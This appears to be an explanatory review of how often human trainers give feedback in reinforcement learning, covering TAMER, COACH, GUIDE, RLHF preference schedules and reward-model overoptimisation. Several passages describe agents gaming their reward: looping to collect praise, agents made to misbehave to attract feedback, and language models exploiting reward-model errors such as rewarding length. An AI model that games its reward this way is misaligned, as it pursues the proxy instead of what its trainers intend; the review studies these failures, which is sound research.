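On five real tasks, *UniIntervene* reports 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL and an average success rate 8.6% higher. A program took over part of the supervision by detecting when the robot was stuck and steering it towards a recoverable state. The robot may therefore have received as much help as with HIL-SERL, but less of it from a person. A later version, *UniIntervene++* (2026), adapts the timing of this help to the robot's current ability and tracks whether control shifts towards the robot during training.

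These schedules reduce help over time, whereas Harnack and colleagues suggest increasing it. The kind of help may explain the difference. The teacher in Harnack and colleagues' study only blocked moves and never showed the arm a better one, so very frequent correction early on deprived the arm of experience and taught it little. A person who takes control of a robot can lead it to its first successes, which matters a great deal when the only positive reward comes at the end of the task, as it does for Zhao and colleagues. Later, the same demonstrations can limit the robot, because it may be able to do better than the person.

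Intervention rates also fall without a schedule, because people who step in when a robot stalls do so less often as it improves. Similarly, bandwidth feedback becomes rarer as a person's errors shrink. A falling intervention rate is therefore evidence that the robot is learning, but it does not show that less help caused the improvement.

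## How often do human trainers give feedback, and what happens when they stop?

Human trainers give feedback often, at a rate that depends partly on how the agent behaves. In one study, they gave about three rewards for every four actions, and the rate rose during training. When trainers stop, what happens depends mainly on how the agent's algorithm handles silence. The agent may keep its policy unchanged, continue learning from another source of reward, or process silence as negative feedback and unlearn correct behaviour. Experiments with human trainers have not shown a guidance effect, but hardly any varied the frequency of feedback and then tested the agents without a trainer.

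### What makes trainers respond more or less?

For *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to combine flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Trainers could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment by dragging the mouse, and they trained for as long as they liked. The experimenter then tested how much of the task Sophie could do alone and paid each trainer based on the result. All but one of the trainers succeeded in teaching Sophie the task.

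Thomaz and colleagues found that the ratio of rewards to actions averaged 0.77 and rose over the first three quarters of training, until many people were giving about one reward per action. The researchers had expected feedback to become rarer as people got used to the task. In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, which took a while because Sophie explored almost at random and then seemed to improve all at once.

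On average, 69.8% of each person's rewards were positive. Most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong, so her progress can't explain the bias. Some trainers believed she would learn better from encouragement. They may also have given up on criticism because she showed no immediate reaction to it.

Many of the rewards were hints about what to do next rather than judgements of what Sophie had done. Trainers could click on an object to show what a reward was about. Although the instructions described these messages as feedback, 15 of the 18 people rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. The algorithm ignored the clicks and credited every reward to Sophie's most recent action, so a hint could reinforce an irrelevant action. Counting a trainer's signals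 therefore overstates how often the agent receives a usable judgement.

Knox, Glass and colleagues tried to change how often trainers gave feedback in two experiments, reported in *How humans teach agents* (2012). Students trained agents to play Tetris, a computer game in which the player fits falling pieces together to complete rows. After each piece, the trainer could press one key to reward the agent or another to punish it. At regular intervals, the researchers froze a copy of each agent's policy and had it play 20 games without a trainer.

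In one experiment, 27 students knew that they were teaching the agent, and 30 believed that they were criticising a recording. The groups gave feedback equally often and their agents played equally well, although Knox and colleagues had thought that the teachers might stop responding once the agent seemed good enough, or might pay closer attention. A statistical comparison favoured "no difference" by more than four to one. The wording of the instructions may have mattered more. Trainers responded less often in the other experiment, where the researchers asked for feedback only when the trainer felt it was necessary.

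That experiment tested whether an agent can attract feedback by misbehaving. The program kept a running estimate of how often the trainer responded, with most weight on the last few moves. After a long run of steady feedback, one step without feedback cut the estimate from 100% to 20%, and a second cut it to 4%. As the estimate fell, the agent became more likely to make a move it rated poorly. Thirty students trained these agents. Another 30 trained agents whose poor moves depended on when a different trainer had stopped giving feedback, and 19 trained agents that always made the move they rated best.

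Across all the trainers, the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. Knox and colleagues then analysed only the 36 trainers whose agents had learned to play reasonably well, reasoning that a deliberate mistake stands out only if the agent usually does better. Among them, trainers whose silence caused their agents to make mistakes gave somewhat more feedback than trainers whose agents always made their best move (p < 0.1). Knox and colleagues conclude that misbehaviour increases feedback, but the evidence is weak because the result misses the usual 5% threshold and comes from a subset chosen by outcome, with ten people in one of the two groups.

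Any extra feedback did not help the agents. In the full sample, when playing alone, agents that had always made their best move did significantly better than either misbehaving group. One possible explanation is that feedback on bad moves teaches an agent to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, which does little to help it find the best move. The trainers may also have become frustrated and judged moves less carefully.

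### How frequent praise can create loops

Trainers who mostly praise can mislead an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which tries to collect as much reward as possible over the whole attempt. Suppose that a trainer gives +1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for every step away from it. An agent one step from the goal earns 1 by finishing. If it steps back and then forward again for ever, it earns

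γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the total discounted reward from looping is about 50, so the agent does better by never finishing. With γ = 0.5, the total is only 0.67, and finishing is better. The two choices are equal at a γ of about 0.62, so any lower value removes the incentive to loop. A trainer could also remove it by punishing each step back as strongly as they praise each step forward, but people who favour praise may not do so. Programmers can write reward terms that cannot create loops, but it is unrealistic to expect a person giving feedback with a mouse to follow such a formula.

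Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether real trainers give feedback that rewards walking in circles. They asked 39 people to teach virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. Each person rated each of the 24 possible moves on a small grid, using a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers added up each person's ratings along a six-step circuit that followed part of the path and returned through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, with an average of 1.20, so a dog that wanted as much praise as possible could have kept walking the circuit.

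Trainers had different ideas of what they were judging. Seventeen praised correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 17 praised any move that kept the dog on the path, even if it led away from the house, so their dogs could have accumulated reward by pacing back and forth. Only one person gave feedback that suited a dog trying to maximise its total reward. Yet 92% said afterwards that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback. They apparently understood that a circuit like this would attract the dog but did not expect the dog to exploit it.

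In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight imaginary days. The dog was scripted to improve steadily, behave perfectly on days six and seven, and walk the circuit on day eight. Twenty-four people still gave it a positive total, and the average across the whole group was 0.67. Their praise for correct steps had weakened since day three but had not disappeared, and Ho and colleagues suggest that some trainers were weaning the dog off rewards. Sophie's trainers had sent rewards more often as she improved, so the number of rewards and their size can change in opposite directions.

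The dogs' moves were scripted, so these experiments show that people leave loops an agent could find, but they don't show that an agent would find them. Ho and colleagues conclude that trainers use praise to tell the learner whether an action was correct, and expect the learner to understand it that way. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later defended the same view in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*.

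### TAMER: acting on a model of the trainer

TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced, avoids loops by ignoring future feedback altogether, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. It assumes that the trainer has already considered the long-term effects of an action before judging it. The agent therefore needs only to learn which actions the trainer likes. At each step, the program does the following:

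1. It checks whether the trainer has given any feedback since the previous step.
2. If so, it compares that feedback with its model's prediction for the previous action and adjusts the model to reduce the error. If not, it leaves the model alone.
3. It predicts the feedback for every action now available.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

This places more responsibility on the trainer. Someone who rewards only final success can't teach a TAMER agent to succeed, because the agent never connects an early step with a later reward.

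In fast tasks, the program also has to work out which action the trainer was judging. Knox and Stone tested TAMER on the hill-climbing task Mountain Car, in which the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. They assumed feedback arrived between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the behaviour, and they spread the credit evenly over that window, so no single action could receive more than about 38% of it.

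Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents completed an average of 66 rows per game. A comparable algorithm that learned without a person took about 120 games to reach 50 rows per game. Other algorithms eventually completed hundreds of thousands of rows, but only after thousands of games, so the trainers helped agents learn faster rather than reach a higher final skill.

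Most of these trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further. TAMER does not count silence as feedback and uses no other reward, so the agents stopped learning and played with a fixed policy from then on. Their scores still varied because the order of pieces in Tetris is random, but their play did not get worse without the trainer.

### COACH: judgements relative to current behaviour

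TAMER's model assumes that a trainer judges the same action in the same situation roughly the same way each time. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption with their virtual dog. They told each volunteer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching the goal, and for two walks it behaved accordingly. On the third walk, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden tiles but was longer than necessary.

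Whether people praised or criticized the first step of that walk depended on what the dog had done before, even though the step was the same each time. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen a bad dog gave the step an average of +9.8, those who had seen an alright dog gave it −18.3, and those who had seen a good dog gave it −10.8.

The same thing happens when people rate whole performances. In *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran six experiments with 900 online participants, who rated recordings of agents playing Atari video games from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent). In all three games tested, people rated a middling agent higher if they had just watched a beginner and lower if they had just watched an expert. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. In Pong, the effect was no longer significant when the agent being rated was nearly as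 good as the expert.

Ramesh and colleagues regard the effect as a bias that could damage training. They simulated trainers whose rewards shrank as the agent's best score rose. When the rewards fell exponentially with each new record, agents averaged 0.3 points in Breakout by the end, compared with 24.2 for agents that received undistorted rewards. But when the rewards fell only once, halfway through training, and by a gentler rule, agents scored higher than with undistorted rewards in all four games. The researchers chose how fast the rewards would shrink instead of estimating it from the human ratings, so the simulations don't measure how much harm real trainers do.

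MacGlashan and colleagues take the opposite view, that relative judgements are useful if the algorithm interprets them correctly. Their algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour:

advantage = value of the action − average value of what the agent would do

Suppose the right action is worth 10 and the only alternative is worth 0. An agent that chooses correctly 20% of the time averages 2, so a correct choice has an advantage of 8. Once it is correct 90% of the time, the advantage is 1, and when it is always correct, the advantage is 0. A trainer who praises in proportion to the advantage will praise less and less as the agent improves. Under the same formula, a trainer can praise a poorly performing dog for a mediocre action but criticize a better one for the same action.

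COACH makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, by an amount that depends on the size of the feedback. When the trainer gives no feedback, the action's likelihood stays the same. The trainer can therefore gradually stop giving praise without signaling the end of training, and the agent keeps what it has learned.

In TAMER, an agent can unlearn a correct action if the trainer's praise for it shrinks over time. If a trainer first gives 10 for an action and later only 1, the model lowers its predicted reward for that action, perhaps below that of a worse one. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real robot. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after a single reward for doing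 so it moved forward. The researchers designed this demonstration to expose the problem, and one of them was the trainer, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter it.

A trainer can fade praise for a TAMER agent by giving it less often, which leaves the agent's model intact, or by making it weaker, which can cause the agent to forget what it learned.

### What does silence mean?

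TAMER and COACH both ignore silence, but a trainer's silence may be informative. Dog trainers often give treats for correct behaviour and nothing for mistakes, so a dog can learn from a missing treat that it was wrong. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) presents algorithms that use this information.

Their model has three settings for each trainer. One is the probability of misjudging an action (ε). The others are the probabilities of staying silent after an action that the trainer thinks is correct (μ₊) or incorrect (μ₋). If the action really was correct, the probability of silence is

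(1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

and if it was incorrect, the two silence probabilities change places. The table applies this formula with ε = 0.1, and with 0.1 or 0.9 for the chance of silence. The last column assumes that the action was equally likely to be correct or incorrect beforehand. The session counts come from two online studies in which people trained virtual agents.

| Trainer's strategy | Training sessions | Silence after a correct action | Silence after an incorrect action | Chance that an action met by silence was correct |
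|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to both | 93 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Mostly rewards | 125 | 18% | 82% | 18% |
| Mostly punishes | 6 | 82% | 18% | 82% |
| Seldom responds | 3 | 90% | 90% | 50% |

More than half of the sessions followed a strategy in which silence suggests a mistake. An algorithm that assumed silence meant approval would have been wrong in most of those cases, and one that ignored silence would have discarded useful evidence. The algorithms in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin et al., 2014) can also estimate a trainer's strategy during training. In user studies, this approach learned a simple task faster than algorithms that treated feedback as a number.

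The approach is risky if the trainer leaves and nobody tells the program. Suppose that an agent has two possible actions and a trainer who mostly rewards. With the settings in the table, each reward multiplies the odds that the action is correct by nine, and each silence divides them by about 4.6. After three rewards the odds are 729 to 1, but five silent repetitions bring them below even. The agent would then try the wrong action, meet silence again and switch back, so an almost perfect policy would become one that was right about half of the time.

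This invented example resembles the guidance effect, but the loss occurs because the agent misinterprets the trainer's absence. An agent that had been rewarded more often would take longer to switch, because each reward adds to the evidence it has when the silence begins. With six rewards instead of three, the agent would need nine silent repetitions before it switched.

### When the trainer leaves and learning continues

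An agent that learns only from a person can at best keep its policy when that person leaves. To improve further, it needs another source of reward. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, combined a neural-network version of TAMER, called Deep TAMER, with DQN, an algorithm that learns to predict the total future reward from the task itself. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

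α_q Q + α_h H

where Q is the predicted reward from the task, H is the predicted human feedback, and the two α's are weights. Both weights start at 1. The program reduces α_h by 0.01% at every step, so the trainer's influence halves about every 6,900 steps. This is a form of fading that requires nothing from the trainer, who can keep responding at the same rate while the feedback counts for less.

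Arakawa and colleagues tested DQN-TAMER with a simulated trainer in a small maze and a small taxi game, in which the agent had to collect a passenger and then deliver them. The trainer gave +1 if a move brought the agent closer to its current target and −1 otherwise. The researchers varied how often the trainer responded and whether its feedback arrived up to two steps late. They compared DQN-TAMER with DQN alone, Deep TAMER alone, and a version of DQN that added the feedback to the task's reward, and averaged 30 runs of each.

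More frequent feedback led to faster learning and higher scores for every algorithm that used it. Infrequent feedback hurt Deep TAMER most. When feedback was delayed, simply adding it to the reward no longer helped, because the agent credited the feedback to the wrong moves. DQN-TAMER performed best with rare and late feedback.

In a further test, the simulated trainer permanently stopped giving feedback after 30 attempts. DQN-TAMER kept improving by using the task's reward and outperformed the other methods in both worlds. Deep TAMER stopped improving but did not lose skill, so this was not a guidance effect. The experiment also did not compare agents given frequent feedback with agents given rare feedback before the trainer stopped.

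*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes DQN-TAMER's advantage as slight and questions whether a rule based on distance can represent a person. Human feedback is mostly positive, depends on the agent's policy and changes over time, and the simulated trainer's feedback did none of these things. Arakawa and colleagues also trained a small robot car with a real person, using a camera and a program that classified facial expressions as approval or disapproval. The car learned to get through a maze even though the program misread about 15% of the expressions.

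*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) replaced each trainer who stopped with a model of that trainer. Fifty adults with no knowledge of the algorithm each guided agents in a bowling game, a treasure hunt in a maze and a game of hide-and-seek. They gave continuous feedback by moving a mouse pointer up and down a scale, so the agent received a judgement for every decision. The program shifted this feedback by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time and added it to the task's own reward.

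While the person gave feedback, a neural network learned to predict it from the agent's situation and action. After ten minutes the person stopped, and the network supplied the feedback for another ten. The network plays the same role as a reward model trained on comparisons, except that it learns from a continuous stream of scores.

The researchers tested the agents every minute or two under conditions not used in training. In the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than the same learning algorithm's without a trainer, and it matched that algorithm's performance in half the time. In bowling, a simpler game, all the methods performed about equally well. People who did better on tests of skills such as mental rotation tended to train better agents. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 7.522 for this, which must be an error because a correlation can't exceed 1.

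These results show that ten minutes of dense human feedback can give an agent a lasting advantage. They do not establish that the substitute trainer helped, because the agents kept receiving the task's reward after the person stopped, and Zhang and colleagues did not run a comparison in which agents spent the second ten minutes with that reward alone. Their evidence for the substitute is a set of examples in which its predictions looked sensible on new attempts.

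The substitute also assumes that feedback depends only on the situation and the action, which the experiment with the virtual dogs contradicted. People raise their standards as the agent improves, but the feedback from a network trained on the first ten minutes still reflects the standards of those minutes, so it may remain positive for behaviour that was impressive for a beginner. GUIDE's agents valued future reward highly (γ = 0.99), so outdated positive feedback could in principle lead them into loops. In the maze games, a penalty for every step and a limit of 15 seconds per attempt made looping less rewarding.

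## How often must human preferences be collected during training?

People usually need to supply preferences at several points during training, because a reward model fitted to early behaviour becomes unreliable as the agent changes. They can still give judgements far less often than the agent receives rewards. If they stop while training continues, the reward model's scores may keep rising even while the agent's behaviour gets worse. This problem differs from the guidance effect because the agent still receives feedback on everything it does, but that feedback has become misleading.

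### From choices to rewards

In preference learning, a program fits a reward model to a person's choices between pairs of behaviours, and the agent trains on the model's scores. The usual link between choices and rewards is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the model's rewards for the steps of clips A and B add up to S_A and S_B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

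e^(S_A) / (e^(S_A) + e^(S_B))

Suppose the model assigns rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to the three steps of clip A, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 to those of clip B. The totals are 1.5 and 0.5, so the model predicts a 73% probability that the person will choose A. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if the person chooses B. If the person chooses B, the program reduces the penalty by raising the rewards for B's steps and lowering those for A's.

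A single comparison can't show which step made a clip better, but a reward model fitted to many comparisons gives higher reward to the kinds of step that keep appearing in preferred clips. It can then score any step, including ones nobody has watched.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots without showing them the real score. In the Atari games, people answered 5,500 comparisons over a run of 50 million steps, or about one per 9,000 steps. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so people watched at most 0.55% of the agent's behaviour, but the agent still received a reward on every step.

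On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. The Atari results were mixed. In Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the real score. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

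### Short clips and a falling rate of questions

Christiano and colleagues also tested how much behaviour each comparison should cover. On the robot tasks, they found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to reach the same result with single frames than with clips. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame.

The best clip length therefore depends on whether the number of judgements or the trainer's time is the limit. Longer clips are better if judgements are limited. If time is limited, very short clips waste it because people need a moment to understand any scene, and long clips take proportionally longer to watch. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which viewing time was roughly proportional to length, which was between one and two seconds. People answered in three to five seconds on average.

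The rate of questions fell during training. For the Atari games, 500 comparisons came from an untrained agent. After T steps of training, the rate was roughly proportional to

5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

The rate of comparisons had halved by 5 million steps and fallen to about 9% of its initial value by 50 million. By this formula, people gave about 46% of the remaining comparisons in the first fifth of training and 8% in the last fifth.

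Christiano and colleagues used this schedule to get a good reward model early and enough later judgements to keep it up to date. The schedule resembles fading, but it was not meant to make the agent practise without feedback. They did not test it against a constant rate.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested collecting all the judgements before training, using simulated labels. The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, because the early judgements had captured only part of the game's goal. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

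### Why judgements go stale

A reward model always contains errors, and training selects for behaviour that the model scores highly. Some of that behaviour is good, and some scores highly only because of an error. If true quality and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that the model scores two points above average will be, on average, only one point better than average.

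This effect makes progress slower than the scores suggest, but it can't explain why quality would fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) attribute the fall mainly to behaviour unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the original comparisons, the reward model may reward length in general. The agent then keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps.

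More labels of the same kind don't fully solve this problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons of the original agent's behaviour may produce the wrong reward model for a later agent. The argument applies when the reward model is too simple to represent human preferences exactly, because the model that best fits preferences about early behaviour is then generally not the best fit for later behaviour.

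### How far can training go before quality falls?

Measuring this decline with people would take a very large number of judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a simulated teacher, a large reward model whose scores they treated as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models against these smaller models. The language-model experiments described below, on repeated collection and choice of questions, also replaced human judges with programs, so they do not capture human fatigue or changing standards.

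Gao and colleagues measured how far training had moved the agent with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the agent's answers have the same probabilities as before and grows as they diverge. If d is the square root of this quantity, the change in true quality under reinforcement learning was close to

d(α − β log d)

They also tested a method called best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Its formula was

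d(α − βd)

In both, α describes the initial gain and β the damage from optimising too far. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to its starting level when d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

More labels raised true quality and reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels helped substantially, but training on the same labels four times did not. Christiano and colleagues' robots needed only 700 comparisons, so the threshold is not universal.

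The problem can occur without a separate reward model. Some newer methods adjust a language model directly to make preferred answers more likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the number of comparisons, M, limits the possible gain. Their theory treats training as picking the best of many random draws. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above it. The achievable gain grows roughly as

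√(min(log M, K))

where K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Raising K far beyond log M risks over-optimisation, and keeping it far below wastes labels. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by only about 2.3.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), this 500-fold increase would raise it by about 40%. For the smallest reward models, the data were consistent with both √(log M) and log M, but clearly inconsistent with growth in proportion to M or √M. Extra labels therefore bring steeply diminishing returns. But all these comparisons used answers from the original language model, so the result applies to collecting preferences once.

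### One round, several rounds or continuous collection

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of collecting fresh labels in k rounds. If each round covers an equal share of the distance d, the final quality rises by

βd log k

Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so each new reward model has to be as good as the first.

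Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a small language model. In each round, they had a simulated teacher compare answers to 1,000 instructions, then trained a new reward model and then a new policy. Over-optimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared, and the gains levelled off after the third. Policies from the first round collapsed if training took them far enough from the original model. Policies from the fourth round avoided this collapse when each round restarted from that model.

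Keeping the labels from all rounds worked best, but it gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first, which alone could explain the improvement between rounds. Recent labels also seem to have value of their own, because reward models trained only on the newest labels did much better in the fourth round than in the first with the same amount of data. Christiano and colleagues had kept only the latest 3,000 labels in their Atari experiments so that new ones would carry enough weight. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that discarding old labels can hurt performance, at least when there are few labels.

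Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four schedules on a language model with nine billion parameters:

- One-off collection gathers every comparison from the original model's answers, then trains.
- Periodic collection retrains the reward model and the policy after every 25,600 comparisons.
- Continuous collection updates both after every 64 comparisons.
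- Guided collection is also continuous, but chooses pairs of answers about which the reward model is uncertain.

Every schedule uses one comparison per prompt, so the simulated judge does the same amount of work for a given number of prompts. The schedules differ in which version of the agent wrote the answers.

All three alternatives did much better than one-off collection. Guided collection needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match what one-off collection achieved with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project a 1,000-fold reduction in labels at one million labels, but they extrapolate from curves fitted to at most 200,000. The tenfold reduction also reflects the choice of questions and other changes to the algorithm, so it overstates the effect of frequent collection alone.

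Frequent collection did not guarantee stable training either. Earlier continuous algorithms improved for a time and then got sharply worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal. Without this change, they had to slow the learning or go back to an earlier version of the agent, and both gave worse results.

Reweighting old labels can also keep them useful for longer. Ackermann and colleagues periodically retrained the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current agent was more likely to write. If the agent had become twice as likely to write each of two answers, that pair would count four times as much, although in practice they made the weights much more even. On a summarisation task, the agent's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6% with no new labels.

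Most of the improvement may come from a change other than reweighting. The method also modified a penalty that normally keeps the agent close to the original model, making it keep the agent close to its most recent version instead. In a comparison with one run per method, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

### Which comparisons are worth asking for?

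Some pairs of answers provide more information for training the reward model than others, so the choice of pairs matters when people can answer only a few questions. Asghari and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment is positive or negative. A choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." reveals almost nothing, while a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" is informative. Their program generated 16 answers to each prompt and used 100 variants of the reward model to predict the preferred answer in each pair. It then requested a preference for the pair on which the variants disagreed most.

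Christiano and colleagues had used the same idea with three reward models. It made performance worse on some tasks, and they called it a crude approximation to the real value of a question. Later results on control tasks are also uneven. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that chosen questions did much worse than random ones on two of 12 tasks. It also suggests that crowd labels are hard to learn from because the people may hold different preferences. Disagreement between models may then reflect disagreement between people, which more questions won't remove. One response, described in the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is to choose the annotator as well as the question.

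In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from choosing which pairs of answers to label, rather than picking them at random, for language models of up to seven billion parameters. They collected labels continuously and used the same number for both methods. Chosen pairs did not consistently produce better models, and each cycle of questions and updates took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable model's answers already vary enough for random pairs to be informative.

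The exception was the two-billion-parameter Gemma model when it was trained to be harmless. With random pairs, some runs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 or 12 percentage points, depending on the judge. Accuracy hardly changed with chosen pairs.

These results conflict less with those of Asghari and colleagues than they seem to. Oh and colleagues tested one selection rule, in which they chose prompts with unpredictable answers and then the pairs of answers that the agent already rated furthest apart. A large gap may mean that the better answer is obvious. Asghari and colleagues instead looked for disagreement about which answer would win. They also used a separate reward model and found that methods without one, like those Oh and colleagues studied, were not competitive.

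Other recent work also favours careful selection. Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports better results from steering the agent towards answers that past comparisons provide little information about. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee on the number of labels needed, which depends on the difficulty of the problem. Whether selection is worthwhile seems to depend on the selection rule and the cost of a label. Twenty times the computing time may be acceptable if each judgement requires a doctor, but not if a cheap program supplies it.

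### Is the decline a guidance effect?

If training stops when people stop giving preferences, the agent's policy stays the same, so any decline comes from further training against the old reward model. During that training the agent still receives feedback from the reward model and follows it too closely, whereas a person in a no-feedback test receives none. A closer human comparison would be someone who keeps practising with a faulty stopwatch.

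Extra feedback also has the opposite effect to the one the guidance hypothesis predicts. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, agents whose reward models had learned from more comparisons reached higher quality and deteriorated less as optimisation continued after the human judging had ended.

An agent can't keep improving safely without new human judgements. How soon it needs them depends on how much its behaviour has changed, so a fixed number of steps between questions is only a rough guide. Waiting too long can do lasting damage. When Wolf and colleagues continued training agents that had already over-optimised, instead of restarting from the original model, two rounds of new labels did not restore them. Long training had made the agents' answers less varied, which left little good behaviour for the new reward model to reinforce. By contrast, Schmidt and Shapiro thought that a trial or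 two with feedback might be enough to correct a person's drifting aim.

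## How much does an agent gain, in theory, from having parts of an attempt judged separately?

The gain depends mainly on how much information each judgement gives. If the trainer reports reward as a number, an agent usually gains little from receiving a separate number for each part of an attempt. The gain can be large in some cases, such as tasks in which one wrong step ruins the whole attempt, where an agent may learn quickly with separate judgements and hardly at all without them. If the trainer only answers yes or no, judging shorter parts can help greatly, because the verdict on a long attempt may be the same for almost anything the agent does.

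### Credit assignment

Suppose a robot makes 24 moves, each either good or bad, and the trainer reports only that 17 were good. The robot faces the credit assignment problem because it doesn't know which of the 346,104 possible sets of 17 moves is the right one. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) note in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that this problem is especially severe in long tasks, where many combinations of actions could have led to the same outcome.

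An agent whose trainer scores only whole attempts can still learn the value of each move by comparing attempts. If two attempts differ only in the ninth move and score 17 and 16, that move accounts for the difference. With enough varied attempts, the agent can estimate the value of every move, much as one solves a set of simultaneous equations. It needs more attempts if the scores contain random errors. The theoretical question is how many more attempts it needs than an agent whose trainer judges the parts separately.

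### Segments and regret

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) studies how learning depends on m, the number of equal segments in an attempt of H steps. After each segment, the agent receives either the segment's total reward, with some noise, or a yes-or-no answer. Yes is the more likely answer when the true total is above zero.

They measure learning by regret, the reward that an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. If V* is the expected return of the best policy and Vₖ is that of the policy the agent uses on attempt k, the regret after K attempts is

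(V* − V₁) + (V* − V₂) + … + (V* − V_K)

If the best policy earns 20 per attempt and the agent's policies earn 12, 16 and 19, the agent's regret after three attempts is 8 + 4 + 1 = 13. An agent therefore needs to learn quickly to keep its regret low.

Du and colleagues proved an upper bound on a particular algorithm's regret and a lower bound that no algorithm can beat on the hardest tasks. Both grow roughly with √K, so the average loss per attempt shrinks as the number of attempts, K, increases.

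### Why yes or no is a poor verdict on a long attempt

With yes/no feedback, the upper bound contains the factor

exp(H·r_max / (2m))

where r_max is the largest reward or penalty possible on one step. The lower bound contains nearly the same factor, so a better algorithm could not remove it. The table shows its size for H = 24 and r_max = 1. The last two columns compare a policy that earns 1 on every step with a slightly worse one that earns 0.9.

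| Segments (m) | Factor in the bound | Chance of a "no" per segment at 1 per step | Chance of a "no" per segment at 0.9 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 163,000 | 1 in 26 billion | 1 in 2.4 billion |
| 4 | 20 | 0.25% | 0.45% |
| 24 | 1.6 | 27% | 29% |

When the trainer judges whole attempts, both policies almost always receive a yes, so the agent can't tell which is better. When the trainer judges single steps, the verdicts vary enough for the agent to tell. Most of the improvement comes from the first few divisions of the attempt. Going from one segment to four divides the factor by about 8,000, while going from four to 24 divides it by only 12.

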